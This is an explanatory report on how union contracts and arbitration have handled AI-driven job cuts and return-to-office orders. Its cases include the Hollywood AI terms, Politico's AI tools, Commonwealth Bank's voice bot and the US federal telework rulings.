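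Some NewsGuild contracts accept that AI may eliminate union members' work. They require the employer to offer a transfer with "appropriate training", and enhanced severance for people who leave. The employer can still cut the job, and under this wording it could offer only a short course and a worse position. Transfers also depend on vacancies, and the insurer is unlikely to have 150 vacancies to offer.

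Other contracts require training in how to use AI and follow the employer's ethical rules. The training protects workers from discipline for misusing a tool, but it does not guarantee their jobs.

The PEN Guild's contract requires higher severance when layoffs are related to AI, according to Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*. The employer can avoid the extra cost by giving another reason for the layoffs. Suppose the insurer owes 40,000 for an ordinary redundancy and 60,000 for one caused by AI. If it blames falling sales when it lays off 150 agents, it saves 20,000 on each, or 3 million in total. A higher premium strengthens the incentive to do this, while a payment that applies to every redundancy removes it. Vox Media's contract, for example, gives laid-off staff at least 12 weeks' severance and two weeks' paid notice.

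### Hollywood in 2023 and 2026

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck in May 2023, and AI was among the last issues it settled with the studios. Under the deal, AI cannot count as a "writer", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company cannot require them to. Studios can still give writers AI-generated material, including drafts, but must disclose that it comes from AI.

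The staffing minimum in the 2023 deal may protect more jobs than its AI clauses. Most series must employ at least three writer-producers, and longer series must hire more writers, unless one writer or team writes every episode. Although the minimum does not mention AI, studios must fill these posts however good the software becomes, so the rule protects people looking for work as well as those already employed.

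The writers' 2026 agreement kept the 2023 AI terms and added little to them. According to WGA's summary, companies must notify the Guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and the Guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The companies do not have to pay. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI. The Guild had concentrated on its health fund, which will receive at least $321 million in extra contributions. Writers will rely largely on the 2023 AI terms until the agreement ends in May 2030.

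The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, changed its AI terms more. Its 2023 contract required consent for many uses of digital replicas (AI copies of real performers). It also required producers to notify the union and bargain before using a "synthetic", an AI-generated character that looks like a real person but does not depict anyone in particular. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the new terms.

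| | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Dubbing an actor into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that begin shooting from July 2027 |
| Using a replica that the producer did not make | Consent needed, pay open to negotiation | Consent needed, with pay of at least the standard day rate |
| Using a synthetic in a human role | Notice and bargaining | Notice and bargaining on a fixed schedule, and the synthetic must add "significant additional value" |

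Producers also may not use a performer's replica during a strike if the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work. Members ratified the deal with 91.4% in favour, Screen Daily reported.

Before the talks, observers expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A producer who used a synthetic performer would have paid the union what a human would have earned in the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that studio sources called this a nonstarter because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The contract instead lets the union go to arbitration, where damages may exceed what the human would have earned. It does not define "significant additional value", but the producer must show that a replica of a real actor could not do as well as the synthetic performer.

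The tax would have done more to deter producers from saving money this way. If an actor costs 60 and a synthetic 20, a payment of 60 brings the synthetic to 80, and even free software would save the producer nothing. Under the actual contract, a producer who sees an even chance of paying damages of 60 expects a total cost of 50, and so still expects to save 10. Damages of 100 would raise the expected cost to 70. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argues that the uncertainty itself deters producers. He expects each case to take about a month, which is costly for a production with a shooting schedule. His view is untested because no arbitrator has yet had to decide what the phrase means.

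### Three agreements outside the media

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, studied three unions with roughly 30,000 members between them. Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers* draws a different lesson from each:

- The Financial Services Union (FSU) in Ireland found that employers were as unsure about AI as their staff. It used this to present early protections as good for both.
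- SLC-CGIL, an Italian communications workers' union, could not stop AI tools from arriving but secured a part in governing their use.
- SEIU Local 668 negotiated with the state of Pennsylvania. Its case suggests seeking a broad agreement first, then using effects bargaining or copying the terms into other unions' contracts to reach more workers.

All three built on existing labour law or older technology agreements. The Irish case is useful because it covers finance, where American unions have almost no presence. But the studies are based on interviews with the unions and, in Pennsylvania, the employer, and they do not measure whether the unions' involvement saved anyone's job. A union that helps govern an AI system can influence how it affects staff, but the employer still decides how many staff it needs. The Partnership on AI concludes that unions may need outside help to design lasting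 protection against displacement.

### Politico

The PEN Guild's members ratified its first contract in 2024 after 20 months of negotiations. That year Politico introduced two AI products without giving notice. Live Summaries published unedited coverage of the Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate near the top of the homepage. Report-Builder produced 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers, with citations to journalists' work.

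The union representing Politico's journalists filed its first grievances in August 2024, and an arbitrator ruled in its favour in November 2025. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports that he found Politico had failed to give the union notice or a chance to bargain. He also found it had ignored a rule that AI used in newsgathering must have human oversight and meet the company's ethical standards. The AI-generated summaries contained uncorrected factual errors, and the AI-generated reports had "glaring errors".

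After months of further talks, Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. These accounts come from the union, and Politico may have had other reasons to drop products that made embarrassing mistakes. Still, this is the clearest case of an AI clause changing an employer's decision.

The outcome of the Politico case depended on the contract's wording, and the rule on human oversight probably mattered more than the notice period. Politico could have fixed the lack of notice by giving 60 days' warning and bargaining, but having an editor review every automatic report would have defeated much of the product's purpose. A more accurate tool with a human reviewer might have been allowed, so the clause gives less protection as AI improves.

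The remedy was also slow, with the ruling coming 15 months after the first grievances and long after the convention and the election. The dispute was about the quality of journalism, not layoffs. Wittenberg told the Reuters Institute that her members had not yet seen any layoffs due to AI. The union said it represented over 270 journalists when it announced the ruling and over 225 when it announced the shutdown. It did not explain the drop, which may have nothing to do with AI.

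### Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, announced it would cut 45 customer service roles because a new voice bot was handling calls. The bank said the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, but staff said calls were rising. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

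The bank's figures look odd even without the staff's evidence. Forty-five full-time agents work about 1,700 hours a week, so the 2,000 calls would have had to take about 50 minutes each for the bot to replace all of that time. The bank had not shown that the work was gone, though it may have expected the bot to take over more calls later.

The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission. In August, before the Commission ruled, the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The 45 workers could stay in their roles, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payout.

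The union does not mention an AI clause in its account of its win. The decisive factor was that staff knew calls were rising, which senior managers had missed or ignored. Under Australian law, a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job, so the rising calls were evidence against the bank's legal position as well as bad publicity. The publicity probably helped too, but nobody outside the bank can say how much. Staff at an American bank without a union could have known just as much about the calls, but they would have had no tribunal to take the case to.

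The victory was small. The 45 roles were half of the 90 the bank had planned to cut, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, and less than 2% of its 2,400 contact-centre staff. It also depended on the bot performing badly, because the same argument would have supported the bank if calls had really fallen enough.

### McClatchy

McClatchy, which owns 30 American newspapers, introduced a tool that rewrites reporters' stories as summaries and video scripts. Unions at several of its papers filed grievances, alleging that the company had broken clauses requiring advance notice of major technological changes.

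CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) compared how two McClatchy papers, one unionized and one not, credit stories produced with the company's AI tool. At the *Sacramento Bee*, whose union contract includes AI terms, reporters keep their names off the AI versions, which carry an editor's name or a general staff credit. At the non-union *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania, the label names the reporter and adds "Produced with AI assistance". A McClatchy executive said the company would use reporters' names wherever a contract did not forbid it. The clause therefore changed the bylines, but the company kept using the tool. Reporters in Idaho feared that refusing a byline would reduce their page views, which managers track.

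In September 2026 McClatchy laid off more than 90 union members at 17 publications, about 40% of those the NewsGuild represented at the company, according to *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (NewsGuild, 2026). *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (Patton, 2026) reported on the day of the cuts that some papers lost up to 30% of their staff. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) found that the *Idaho Statesman* had lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors.

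It is not clear how far AI caused the cuts. American newspapers were cutting staff long before they had AI tools, and a summarising tool cannot do the work of a reporter who covers city hall. But the layoffs show that clauses on notice and bylines can do little to protect jobs when an employer decides to shrink.

### Employers that refuse AI clauses

Some employers accept a rule as policy but resist putting it in a contract. The New York Times' editorial principles forbid using generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review. According to CJR, managers were reluctant to put that rule in the union contract because they wanted flexibility as the technology changed. An executive at the investigative newsroom ProPublica argued that it was too soon to make commitments in a multiyear contract. An employer can rewrite its policy at any time, but a union can take a breach of contract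 to arbitration. Politico lost its case partly because its contract made its ethical standards enforceable.

Some employers in British Columbia have resisted union proposals on AI. At the British Columbia Institute of Technology, the faculty union asked for a joint committee, disclosure of AI surveillance, human review of AI decisions on hiring and discipline, and the addition of AI to the existing clause on technological change. A vice-president said AI was changing too fast for the two sides to agree on wording (Phan Nay, 2026, *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*). The union was not persuaded but had higher priorities, so it dropped the proposals and settled in May. The province's teachers asked only for a committee, and their representative said the employer was "not even willing to discuss it".

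The argument is a fair objection to detailed rules about particular tools but a poor reason to refuse a committee, which exists to deal with change. Film technicians in the same province have had an AI clause since 2025. It requires employers to consult their union, IATSE Local 891, before introducing an AI tool, and protects workers from liability if a tool they have to use infringes copyright.

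In August 2026, an arbitration board refused the union OPSEU's request that Ontario hospitals give notice whenever they anticipated using AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). Hospital staff in Ontario may not strike, so when talks fail, a board writes the terms of the new agreement. This board's award covers 14,000 employees at 57 hospitals.

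The board reasoned that the agreement's article on technological change was already broad enough to include AI. That reasoning still helps OPSEU, which can quote the board if a hospital later claims that AI falls outside the article. But the union failed to get a duty that begins as soon as a hospital expects to use AI. The agreement expires in March 2027, so the union can try again soon.

### Definitions that go out of date

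Tony Winton of the News Media Guild, which represents staff at the Associated Press, compared bargaining over AI to "nailing Jell-O to the wall". Hollywood's AI clauses needed clarifying within three years. Producers can now build a digital replica of an actor from footage shot for the film, without a scan, so SAG-AFTRA's 2026 agreement states explicitly that such a replica has the same protection as one made from a scan. Producers may also make some digital changes to a performance without fresh consent if the changes match what was "scripted". The agreement now specifies that this means a script the actor had received by the time of filming.

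IATSE Local 891's definitions of machine learning and generative AI come from American film contracts negotiated in 2023. Crystal Braunwarth, the local's business representative, says the language still holds up but "definitely needs a revamp".

A clause can avoid many arguments about software by describing what a technology does to workers instead of how it works. FT Specialist's contract covers any new technology that materially affects employees, so it would apply even to a system invented after 2023. The two sides can still argue over what counts as material, but a union is well equipped to argue about effects on people's jobs.

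### Terms that remain untested

The clauses that bear most directly on jobs have the least evidence of how well they work. The PEN Guild had reported no AI layoffs by spring 2026, so its higher severance for such layoffs had not been used. The News Media Guild's contract bars the Associated Press from displacing staff with AI. In 2026 the agency offered buyouts to more than 120 people as it turned towards AI and video. Because buyouts are voluntary, they would probably not break the contract even if AI later did some of the work.

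To enforce a ban on AI layoffs, a union would have to prove that AI was the reason for the cuts. The Commonwealth Bank case suggests that the union would need workload figures from before and after the employer introduced the system. American employers must give a union relevant information when it asks, but a contract clause that specified these figures in advance would leave less to argue about.

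Employers seem to know that guaranteeing jobs could cost them more than limiting how they use AI. The *Seattle Times* agreed not to use AI to interview sources or write stories, but would not guarantee the jobs of copy editors, photographers and others, according to *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* (Kaste, 2026). Staff were still picketing for that guarantee at the end of September.

The next ruling may concern monitoring instead of jobs. In June 2026 the New York Times' technology staff filed two grievances and an unfair labour practice charge, accusing the company of using AI to track their performance in breach of contract, according to Fox News' *New York Times Guild rallies for AI protections and fair contract terms*. They also say the company failed to notify the union, the kind of breach an arbitrator found at Politico.

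## Return-to-office orders

A contract that bans AI layoffs doesn't protect workers who resign. An employer can therefore shrink its workforce by making jobs harder to keep, for example by ordering people back to the office after they have moved away or arranged childcare around working from home. Researchers have measured the resignations that follow such orders, mainly at technology and finance companies. Evidence on the effect of union contracts comes mostly from public-sector arbitration in the United States and Canada, in disputes that had little to do with AI.

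### Resignations in place of dismissals

An employee who resigns normally gets no severance. In the United States, resignations also do not count towards the layoffs that require notice under the WARN Act.

Suppose the imaginary insurer wants to cut 150 of its 400 agents and owes 40 in severance (in thousands, as before) for each one it dismisses. It first orders everyone into the office five days a week, and 40 agents resign. If any agent can do any other's job, the insurer needs to dismiss only 110 and saves 1,600 in severance. But it cannot choose who resigns. If 15 of the 40 handled difficult claims that the bot can't, and each costs 40 to replace, the insurer saves 1,000 in severance on the other 25 but spends 600 on recruitment, for a net saving of 400.

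Generous severance makes an office order more attractive to an employer that wants to cut jobs. If the insurer owed no severance, the 25 resignations wouldn't save it any, and it would still have to replace the other 15 people. A union that wins severance but lets management decide where people work may therefore push the employer towards cutting jobs through resignations, which the severance doesn't cover.

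### How many people leave, and who

*Return to Office Mandates and Brain Drain* (Ding, Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used LinkedIn profiles to follow more than three million technology and finance workers. Turnover rose by about 14% after a company ordered staff back, with larger increases among women and among senior and skilled employees. The companies also took longer to fill vacancies. If 80 of the insurer's 400 agents left in a normal year, a 14% rise would mean about 11 more departures, far short of the 150 it wants. An order that ended fully remote work might drive out more people than this average suggests.

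In *Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution*, Van Dijcke, Gunsilius and Wright (2024) found a similar loss of experience. They used résumés to compare each of Microsoft, Apple and SpaceX with a blend of other companies chosen to resemble it before its order. After the orders, the three companies had fewer senior and long-serving staff than the comparison predicted, and many of those who left seem to have joined large competitors. Because the study covers only three companies, other events there at the time could explain part of the result.

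*Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports an experiment at the Chinese travel company Trip.com, which randomly chose which of 1,612 employees could work from home two days a week. Those employees resigned about a third less often than those who had to come in every day. However, the company was granting home working, and people may resent losing it more than not being offered it.

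Return-to-office orders are a poorly targeted way to make AI-related job cuts. Payroll data suggest that AI has mainly reduced employment among early-career workers, but office orders tend to lead experienced workers to leave.

Some employers have wanted office orders to prompt resignations. In a 2024 survey by BambooHR, which sells personnel software, a quarter of senior executives said they had hoped an office order would lead some staff to leave. In November 2024 Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy, whom Donald Trump had picked to find cuts in the federal government, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that requiring full-time office attendance would cause "a wave of voluntary terminations that we welcome". Trump ordered federal staff back to the office two months later. Other employers deny this aim, including Amazon, whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that the company's five-day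 rule was not a "backdoor layoff".

Return-to-office orders have a much weaker link to AI than to headcount. None of the three studies examined AI, and most of the policies they covered came before software could do much of an office worker's job. An employer that wanted fewer people because of AI could also use these orders to prompt resignations, but a resignation provides little evidence of what management planned to do with the post.

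### WorkSafeBC

WorkSafeBC, British Columbia's workers' compensation agency, lost a dispute over home working because one word was missing from its collective agreement. HRD's *WorkSafeBC broke labour contract with return-to-office mandate, arbitrator rules* describes how the two sides arrived at that wording.

Before the pandemic, just over 200 employees had permission to work from home, for at most 36.25 hours a month. By late March 2020 about 90% of the staff whom the Compensation Employees' Union represented were fully remote. When the two sides negotiated a new agreement in 2022, management asked for the power to "alter" home-working arrangements, and the union refused. They settled on a letter of understanding with two rules:

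- The employer could "suspend or cancel" an arrangement alone, but only for just cause, probation, a performance improvement plan or operational requirements, the last with 45 days' notice.
- Any alteration needed the agreement of both the manager and the employee.

In November 2024 WorkSafeBC told all staff by email that existing arrangements no longer gave it enough "in-person connection and collaboration". It sorted them into five "personas", most of which required one to three days a week in the office. The new schedule began in July 2025, after the union filed a grievance on behalf of about 3,440 employees.

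WorkSafeBC argued that since it could cancel an arrangement, it could also impose a new one on any terms. It added that the union had accepted this by staying silent after three smaller changes. The arbitrator, Najeeb Hassan, rejected both arguments on July 27, 2026. The union had deliberately kept the word "alter" out of the employer's powers and had never given that power back. WorkSafeBC also had not relied on the union's silence, because it believed it was acting under its own policy and management rights.

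Hassan left the two sides to negotiate a remedy, with mediation and then arbitration if they fail. By then staff had worked under the new schedule for almost 13 months. WorkSafeBC can still cancel arrangements for operational reasons, so it may try to reach a similar result that way, but it would have to show that the work required it.

Another union in the province, MoveUP, won changes at ICBC, the public car insurer, without a ruling. Its bulletin *Changes Coming to Ways of Working!* (2026) announced looser rules from September for staff on one of the hybrid schedules. They must come in at least two days a week but no longer have to make up office days they miss, for example through illness. Concessions like these don't allow fully remote work, but they make an office rule easier to live with and probably reduce resignations.

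### Rulings against American federal agencies

In a January 2025 memorandum, President Trump told federal agencies to end remote work, and many cancelled thousands of remote-work arrangements at once. Federal employees cannot legally strike, so their unions turned to arbitration.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its return-to-office order on February 7, 2025. Five days later the National Treasury Employees Union (NTEU) filed its *National Grievance and Unfair Labor Practice Charge* (2025). The union's contract with HHS, which runs until 2028, lets managers end telework only "for cause", such as an emergency or a performance rating below "fully satisfactory". In January 2026 arbitrator Michael Falvo ordered HHS to withdraw the directive and restore the telework arrangements, according to Federal News Network's *Trump's return-to-office memo doesn't override telework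 protections in union contract*.

HHS argued that the president's memorandum overrode the contract. Falvo disagreed because a 1978 law stops agencies from enforcing a new rule that conflicts with a union agreement already in force. Under earlier rulings, a presidential memorandum is also not the kind of government-wide rule that an agency must apply at once. The memorandum itself required agencies to act "consistent with applicable law".

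In July 2026 the Forest Service lost an arbitration case covering about 20,000 employees. The union said its contract allowed managers to revoke telework only over performance or conduct. The agency must restore telework and give people who left because of the return-to-office order a chance to return, according to FEDmanager's *Arbitrator Orders U.S. Forest Service to Restore Telework Agreements for 20,000 Employees*. That would undo some of the headcount cut, although people who have since found work elsewhere may not want to come back.

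The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lost its arbitration case the same month. Its contract required managers to review each employee's eligibility for telework, but the agency had cancelled telework arrangements en masse. PSHRA's *Arbitrator Orders IRS to Restore Telework Arrangements* (2026) reports that the arbitrator ordered the IRS to restore telework to its level before March 8, 2025. He found the agency had not shown that home working harmed its operations. Wagner's *Arbitrator restores telework for IRS workers* (2026) reports that he heard only the union's side because the IRS withdrew from the case.

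The December 2025 ruling at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covered more than 8,000 employees. *EPA union notches win on telework* (Bogardus, 2025) reported that the return-to-office order conflicted with telework protections in the contract and that the agency had wrongly refused to bargain over its effects on staff.

Other agencies lost on narrower grounds. According to *Arbitrator Rules USPTO Violated Federal Labor Law by Eliminating Non-Patents Employee Telework* (Esfandiari, 2026), the Patent Office ended telework for some staff without first bargaining over how to carry out the change. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, had to bargain only over the order's effects on employees' "work/life balance", not over the order itself. With effects bargaining of this kind, staff still have to return to the office.

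### Whether telework returned

Winning an arbitration award did not immediately return federal staff to telework, because agencies can appeal to the Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA), a three-member board with a majority of Trump appointees. At the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the arbitrator, Loconto, ordered a return to the earlier arrangements in *Summary Award of the Arbitrator*. AFGE, the union that won the case, expected an appeal, and a local leader described its members as "in a holding pattern". The Social Security Administration also lost a telework case, in March 2026, and appealed. *SSA Appeals Arbitrator Ruling On Telework* (2026) explains that the agency did not have to comply while the appeal was pending.

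The FLRA upheld the HHS award in October 2026, 20 months after the union filed its grievance. Heckman (2026) reported in *HHS telework rollback challenge upheld by FLRA* that board members thought the department had used generative AI to draft its brief, because many citations were "fictitious, erroneous, or irrelevant". A better-argued appeal might have been more likely to succeed. It is unclear how many HHS employees have resumed telework.

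Appeals can take much longer than that. In one Customs and Border Protection (CBP) case, the agency appealed in April 2023 and the FLRA decided in August 2026, more than three years later. Few people who object strongly to an office order can wait that long to learn whether it was lawful.

Even after winning two arbitration cases against the IRS, NTEU said the agency might appeal or ignore the decisions, according to Federal News Network's *NTEU wins two cases for employee members against the IRS* (2026).

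The administration has also moved against the contracts themselves, and an employer that can end a contract does not need to win a dispute over what it means. In March 2025 Trump signed an executive order removing bargaining rights at many agencies on national security grounds. BioSpace's *HHS Will No Longer Recognize Employee Unions* reported that HHS later moved to stop recognising unions for thousands of its staff. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, an arbitrator suspended a telework grievance because the executive order had left the union's contractual rights uncertain. The grievance concerned an earlier policy, and the department imposed a stricter one while the case was pending, according to AFGE Local 17 (2026).

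In September 2026 NTEU argued that a recent FLRA decision showed it could not get redress through administrative channels (Wagner, 2026, *FLRA ruling puts ball back in courts' court on Trump's union EOs*). The FLRA backed the HHS award a month later, which suggests that these channels still work in some cases.

Getting an arbitrator may also become harder. The Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service supplies the lists from which the two sides choose one. A new rule lets the agency refuse requests for these lists, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Mediation agency finalizes rule allowing denial of arbitrator requests*. Four unions have asked a court to strike down the agency's restrictions. According to Law360's *Federal Unions Urge Court To Scrap Arbitration Restrictions*, they say the agency granted unions' requests for decades without requiring the employer's consent. If employers gained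 a veto, they could block a grievance before an arbitrator heard it.

### Where employers won

*United States Department of Homeland Security, U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026), a decision of the Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA), shows that a union can win at arbitration and still lose on management rights. Two employees who had worked from home full-time during the pandemic wanted to continue, but the agency offered them four days a week. An arbitrator ordered the agency to allow five because it had not shown that either employee's telework had caused problems. A majority of the FLRA reversed that order.

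The fifth day mattered because a federal employee's home becomes their official place of work if they come in fewer than twice in a two-week pay period. By law, managers decide where an agency's posts are located. A union may negotiate protection for people harmed by such a decision, but the protection must not interfere excessively with the decision. The majority weighed one commute a week for each employee against the agency's loss of control over where its posts were, and sided with the agency. The agency had also blamed costly budgeting errors on too little contact between colleagues, though it did not blame either employee for them. One of the three members dissented on this point.

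Fully remote work is therefore harder for a federal union to protect than a few days a week at home. The FLRA's *Case Digest* (2026) records another 2026 decision, in which the authority held that an agency did not have to bargain over a union's proposal for a remote-work programme. A year earlier, the authority let stand an award finding that an agency owed no further bargaining over a telework change because the agency had followed the agreed procedures, according to the FLRA's *Federal Labor Relations Authority Quarterly Digest Report* (2025).

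Canadian employers have won where the contract gave them discretion. The International Development Research Centre, a public body that funds research, required staff to come to the workplace at least three days in every ten. Under its agreement with the Public Service Alliance of Canada (PSAC), managers could not "unreasonably" deny telework requests. An arbitrator upheld the attendance rule in May 2025 because staff could still ask for exceptions, according to *Arbitrator Upholds Employer's Minimum Workplace Attendance Requirement* by Emond Harnden, the law firm that represented the employer. Individual employees could still file grievances if managers refused every request.

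Québec's government cut its lawyers' remote work from three days a week to two. It did so under a policy that it had discussed with their union but never negotiated, and that let it cancel remote days on reasonable notice. The union asked an arbitrator to suspend the change until a full hearing. She refused in March 2026 because the union had not shown a clear right, as Lessard (2026) explains in *Remote Work For Québec Government Lawyers*. She did not decide whether remote work was a condition of employment, which the law would freeze during contract talks, or only a way of organising work.

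Unions are making much the same argument against Canada's federal government, which since July 6, 2026 has required most of the core public service to attend four days a week instead of three. Pringle (2026), in *Union vows to keep fighting 4-day return-to-office mandate*, reported that two unions, including PSAC, had complained to the federal labour board. One of them objected to a change in employment terms during negotiations. PSAC says on its campaign page, *Remote Works*, that the government's analysis projected savings of up to $6 billion from expanding remote work.

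The rule took effect despite the complaints, and a shortage of desks did more than they did to delay it. Most staff at the immigration department continued to work three days a week in the office until the department could find enough space, according to Morrison (2026), in *Office space scarce as federal public servants return to the office*.

### How much depends on the wording

The outcomes follow the written terms fairly closely:

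| Employer | What the agreement provided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WorkSafeBC | Alterations need the employee's consent | Employer in breach, remedy still open |
| HHS | Managers may end telework only "for cause" | Employer in breach, ordered to restore telework |
| National Park Service | Up to three days of telework in five | Employer in breach |
| IRS | Managers must review each case | Employer in breach, ordered to restore telework |
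| International Development Research Centre | No unreasonable refusal of requests | Attendance rule upheld |
| Québec government | No negotiated term on remote work | Interim order refused |

The Park Service wanted staff in the office half the time, which would have left them two and a half days a week at home. According to Bloomberg Law's summary of the case, the arbitrator found that the contract guaranteed up to three days at home.

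A right to individual review is weaker than a guaranteed number of telework days. PASS, which represents technical staff at the Federal Aviation Administration, acknowledges that its agreements protect the process for deciding on telework, not any particular schedule. Under such a clause, an employer cannot cancel every arrangement in one email, but it could review employees one by one and refuse most of them. At the insurer, 400 separate reviews would take managers a good deal of time, and some agents would probably win their reviews.

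These cases may make contracts look stronger than they are. Unions tend to take their best cases to arbitration and publicise the ones they win. Many of the American agencies were also carrying out a presidential order and went ahead despite their contracts. A private insurer's lawyers would probably read the contract first and look for a lawful way to get the same result, such as cancelling arrangements with the required notice. A private employer that planned job cuts because of AI might also be more willing than those agencies to pay for an exit deal.

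### Staff without a union

Most private-sector workers in the United States have no collectively bargained clause on where they work, so their employer can usually change it unless an individual contract says otherwise. Federal law protects employees who petition together, even without a union, but the employer does not have to agree to anything. In 2023 about 30,000 Amazon employees signed a petition against a rule requiring three days a week in the office. The company kept the rule and raised the requirement to five days in 2025.

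Individual exemptions mainly help people with a disability that makes commuting difficult, and they can be slow to get. HHS expected to need six to eight months to clear a backlog of accommodation requests, and it had restricted telework for employees waiting for an answer. An exemption also protects only the person who gets it, so it does little to limit resignations.

The remaining choice is to leave, which is easier for senior engineers than for call-centre agents. In Canada, a worker who leaves may still have a claim. The British Columbia Court of Appeal ruled in *Cressey Construction Corporation v. Parolin* that a long-accepted work-from-home arrangement can become an essential term of employment, even if unwritten, according to ASPA's *B.C. Court Rules Remote Working Arrangement an Essential Term of Employement* (2026). If an employer ends the arrangement without notice or agreement,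 the law may treat the worker's departure as a dismissal, known as constructive dismissal.

After a finding like this, the employer may owe the worker compensation, which can remove the saving that makes resignations attractive. But each worker has to bring a separate claim, and the law firm Lawson Lundell describes the test as highly fact-specific. An employer that gives reasonable notice is in a much safer position. The worker also has to give up the job to make the claim, and can win money but not a return to working from home.

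## IT work, where few workers are organised

For much of the past two decades, a software engineer who disliked an employer's decision could resign and soon find another job. Few saw a need for a union, and unions represent only about one in 23 American computer workers. Technology companies have since cut tens of thousands of jobs, and most of the people who lost them could rely only on the law and their employer's goodwill. The evidence comes from press reports, court papers and unions' own accounts, which show what happened at particular companies but not how much difference a union would have made.

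### Why IT workers seldom organise

High pay is one of the main reasons few IT workers are organised. Tim Newman of the advocacy group TechEquity told Axios that wages and perks gave Big Tech staff an "illusion of protection". An engineer with a rival job offer could also negotiate alone, and might get more that way than from a union scale that sets pay by experience.

Many technology companies pay staff partly in shares that vest over several years, so employees receive them only if they stay. An engineer who expects a large batch of shares in the spring has good reason to avoid a fight with management in the autumn. The shares also give staff an interest in the company's stock price, which may rise when the company announces job cuts.

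IT work is easy to split between employers. A company's own staff, agency contractors and an overseas supplier may all work on the same product. They often work under different labour laws and cannot easily bargain together. A strike by one group also does less damage if another can take over its work.

Many foreign engineers in the United States hold visas that depend on their employer. If they lose their job, they generally have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave. Permanent residence would end this dependence, but the employer usually has to sponsor the application. In October 2026 the US government suspended six outsourcing companies, including Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys and Cognizant, from the certification programme that most such applications go through, according to IANS's *Will comply with US directive, won't hit workforce,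 says TCS* (2026). TCS replied that it had filed fewer than ten applications in the last two years, which suggests that few of its visa workers were on course for permanent residence even before the suspension.

American labour law also excludes independent contractors, such as freelance developers, and supervisors from the right to bargain collectively. A senior engineer with real authority over colleagues may count as a supervisor.

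Employers can use workplace technology against a union drive. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 documents about campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University, and counted 33 instances of surveillance, more than of any other tactic. The count is not a good measure of how common surveillance is, because the researchers chose campaigns in which technology had played a large part and did not search for the employers' accounts. One of the researchers had helped organise the Boston campaign. The study did not cover software engineers, but they have at least as much reason to worry about surveillance, because they do nearly all their work on systems that the employer controls.

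Staff who work from home cannot talk with colleagues about a union over lunch. For *Organizing in the Digital Age* (2026), Reiber, Chator and colleagues interviewed 17 American workers, some of them in tech, who organised through apps such as Discord, WhatsApp and Slack. The apps were essential to their campaigns, but they created security problems, produced too many messages and made it harder to build trust.

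Some obstacles to organising depended on a strong job market, and they have weakened recently. Rival offers are harder to get, and a worker laid off this year can lose shares they expected to receive next year. Sean Fern, a software engineer and union member, described to Axios a "large groundswell" of organising by tech workers who had realised that even a good engineer could lose a job overnight.

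Contracting, offshoring and the legal exclusions are as much of an obstacle to organising as before. A weak job market also makes visa holders more dependent on their employers, because they may not find a new sponsor within 60 days of losing their jobs. AI gives engineers a reason to organise, but it may also help an employer keep operating if they strike.

### Oracle's layoffs in 2026

On 31 March 2026 the American software company Oracle told a large group of its US employees that they were being laid off. IBTimes UK's *Oracle Layoff Cuts Ties With 30,000 Workers* put the cuts at 30,000, while Tech Times UK's *Oracle's Cold 6 AM Layoff Emails Hit Staff Amid New Wave* (2026) reported that headcount fell by 21,000 over the financial year. Both figures could be right if Oracle was also hiring, or if some people left after the year ended. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres for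 AI, so it may have cut jobs partly to pay for them.

The WARN Act generally requires 60 days' notice only when an employer lays off at least 50 people at a "single site of employment". CXM's *Oracle Rejects Laid-Off Workers’ Petition* explains that companies sometimes treat a remote worker's home as a site with one employee. On that reading, if a company lays off 80 people attached to one office but has classified 35 of them as remote, only 45 count towards the threshold and none of the 80 has a right to notice. The reading is open to challenge, because federal rules assign some workers without a fixed workplace to the office they report to.

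Some former Oracle employees said they regularly worked near an Oracle office on a hybrid schedule and did not know that the company classified them as remote, according to People Matters. Others qualified for notice but said Oracle counted their pay for the notice period towards their severance. Oracle has not commented publicly on either complaint.

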